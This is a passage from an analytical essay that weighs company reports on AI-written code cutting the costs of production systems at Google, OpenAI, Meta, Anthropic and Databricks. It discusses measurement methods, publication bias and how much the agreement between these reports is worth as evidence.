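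The low withdrawal rate results from the whole process, not the model alone. Lin and colleagues report what happened to 10,415 proposed edits targeting three common kinds of waste. Tests stopped about 21% and human reviewers rejected another 32%. Roughly 4,800 went into use, and Google later withdrew about 15 of them. Only 15% of the edits got through for the hardest kind of waste, repeated lookups in a table.

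The rate also counts only harm that somebody noticed. An edit that doesn't change speed still counts as a success, so the saving needs separate evidence. Google gets this evidence from a profiler that samples programs across its data centres. As a new version of a program spreads, the team compare how much computing the edited function uses before and after the edit. This measures working systems, though other changes to the same program can make the edit's effect harder to isolate.

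In 2025 the team put the total saving at more than 2 million processor cores over a year, or over 500,000 a quarter, after adjusting for differences between machines. Lin, Maas and colleagues (2026) presented a revised version at OSDI, a computer systems conference. Its conclusion gives the same total for changed lines of code but puts the saving at "hundreds of thousands" of cores. The revised version may have repeated the old quarterly figure without the words "per quarter", or the team may have changed how they count. If they changed how they count, the reported saving fell severalfold without any change in the code, and readers outside Google could not have found the error in the earlier figure.

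ECO's edits can be useful without being as good as an expert's. In controlled tests, an expert's edits made three small programs 3.59, 1.22 and 1.82 times as fast. The model's typical edit made them between 0.99 and 1.22 times as fast, depending on the program and the wording of the prompt, and its worst ran at 0.03 times the original speed. Lin and colleagues argue that people could write better edits but would never get around to editing so much code. A benchmark that scores the best answer to each problem wouldn't measure how much code ECO can edit.

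### Serving costs at OpenAI

OpenAI has made the broadest claim about a model speeding up its own operation. In July 2026, its *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship, "autonomously rewrote and optimized our production kernels", and that this and the model's other kernel work together cut the cost of serving OpenAI's models by 20%.

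A 20% saving is plausible. If kernels accounted for 80% of the cost (an illustrative figure), they would have to run 1.33 times as fast to save 20% overall, and ordinary tuning has achieved gains like that on neglected code. But OpenAI doesn't identify the old kernels, the models or chips involved, or the months it compared. Serving costs also depend on how long users' questions are and how full the machines are, and OpenAI was improving how it spreads requests across machines in the same period. To attribute the 20% to kernels, it would have had to separate out those effects, and it doesn't describe how it did so.

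The post gives another figure for speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Each correct guess saves a slow step. GPT-5.6 Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the design of the small model it uses and supervised the training, stepping in when hardware failed. OpenAI reports that token generation became more than 15% more efficient. This work is closer to research than choosing tile sizes is, because GPT-5.6 Sol had to train each design to find out how good it was.

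OpenAI has released FpSan, a tool it uses to help check that the model's kernels calculate correctly. Outsiders can run it on their own kernels but not on OpenAI's.

### Figures that are not deployed gains

BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports from Anthropic's internal data that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in 2026 as in 2024. It also reports that Claude achieved a 52-fold speedup on a test of making code faster, compared with fourfold for skilled people. The first figure is an amount of code and the second is a test score, so neither measures how much faster Anthropic trains or serves its models.

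Databricks, a data and AI company, used AI to write kernels for the language model Qwen 3.5 122B. *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* reports that individual kernels, not the whole service, ran 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best ones in vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. vLLM is open source, so outsiders can at least time the baseline. The company warns that miraculous-looking speedups often come from measurement bugs, such as work left over from an earlier run, which is how some of Sakana's kernels passed.

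### What agreement between companies adds

Google, Meta and OpenAI all report that AI-written code has made their production systems cheaper or faster to run. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a company is three times as likely to announce such a gain if AI can improve production code as if it can't. Four announcements would then favour the conclusion that AI can improve production code by 81 to 1 if their sources of error were unrelated, but by only 3 to 1, the same as a single announcement, if they all shared one source of error.

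The companies measured their gains in different ways, which rules out some shared errors. Google's profiler samples C++ programs on CPUs, Meta measured throughput on GPUs and its own chips, and OpenAI reported costs. A bug in a GPU timing script couldn't explain ECO's savings. As with the Gemini kernel, each company would also lose money by keeping slower code.

But all three companies sell AI or depend on investors' confidence in it, so they have a reason to publish successes and keep quiet about failures. If 30 teams had tried this and only four had gained anything, the public record would look much the same as if all 30 had. The companies may also credit AI with improvements that engineers made during the same months. More announcements of the same kind would not correct either problem.

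Peer review makes these reports a little more credible. ISCA, a conference on computer architecture, accepted a version of the KernelEvolve paper, and OSDI accepted ECO. Reviewers can object to a weak baseline or an unclear method, but they can't rerun a measurement in Meta's or Google's data centres.

The agreement among these reports is therefore good evidence that AI can produce worthwhile speedups in production, but much weaker evidence of their usual size. The reported savings range from 1% of Gemini's training time to more than a third of the GPU time that Andromeda needs. No two companies measured the same thing, so one company's figure can't confirm another's. An independent rerun of Meta's published convolution kernel would be better evidence of the size of a gain than another company's announcement, even though it would test only one operation.
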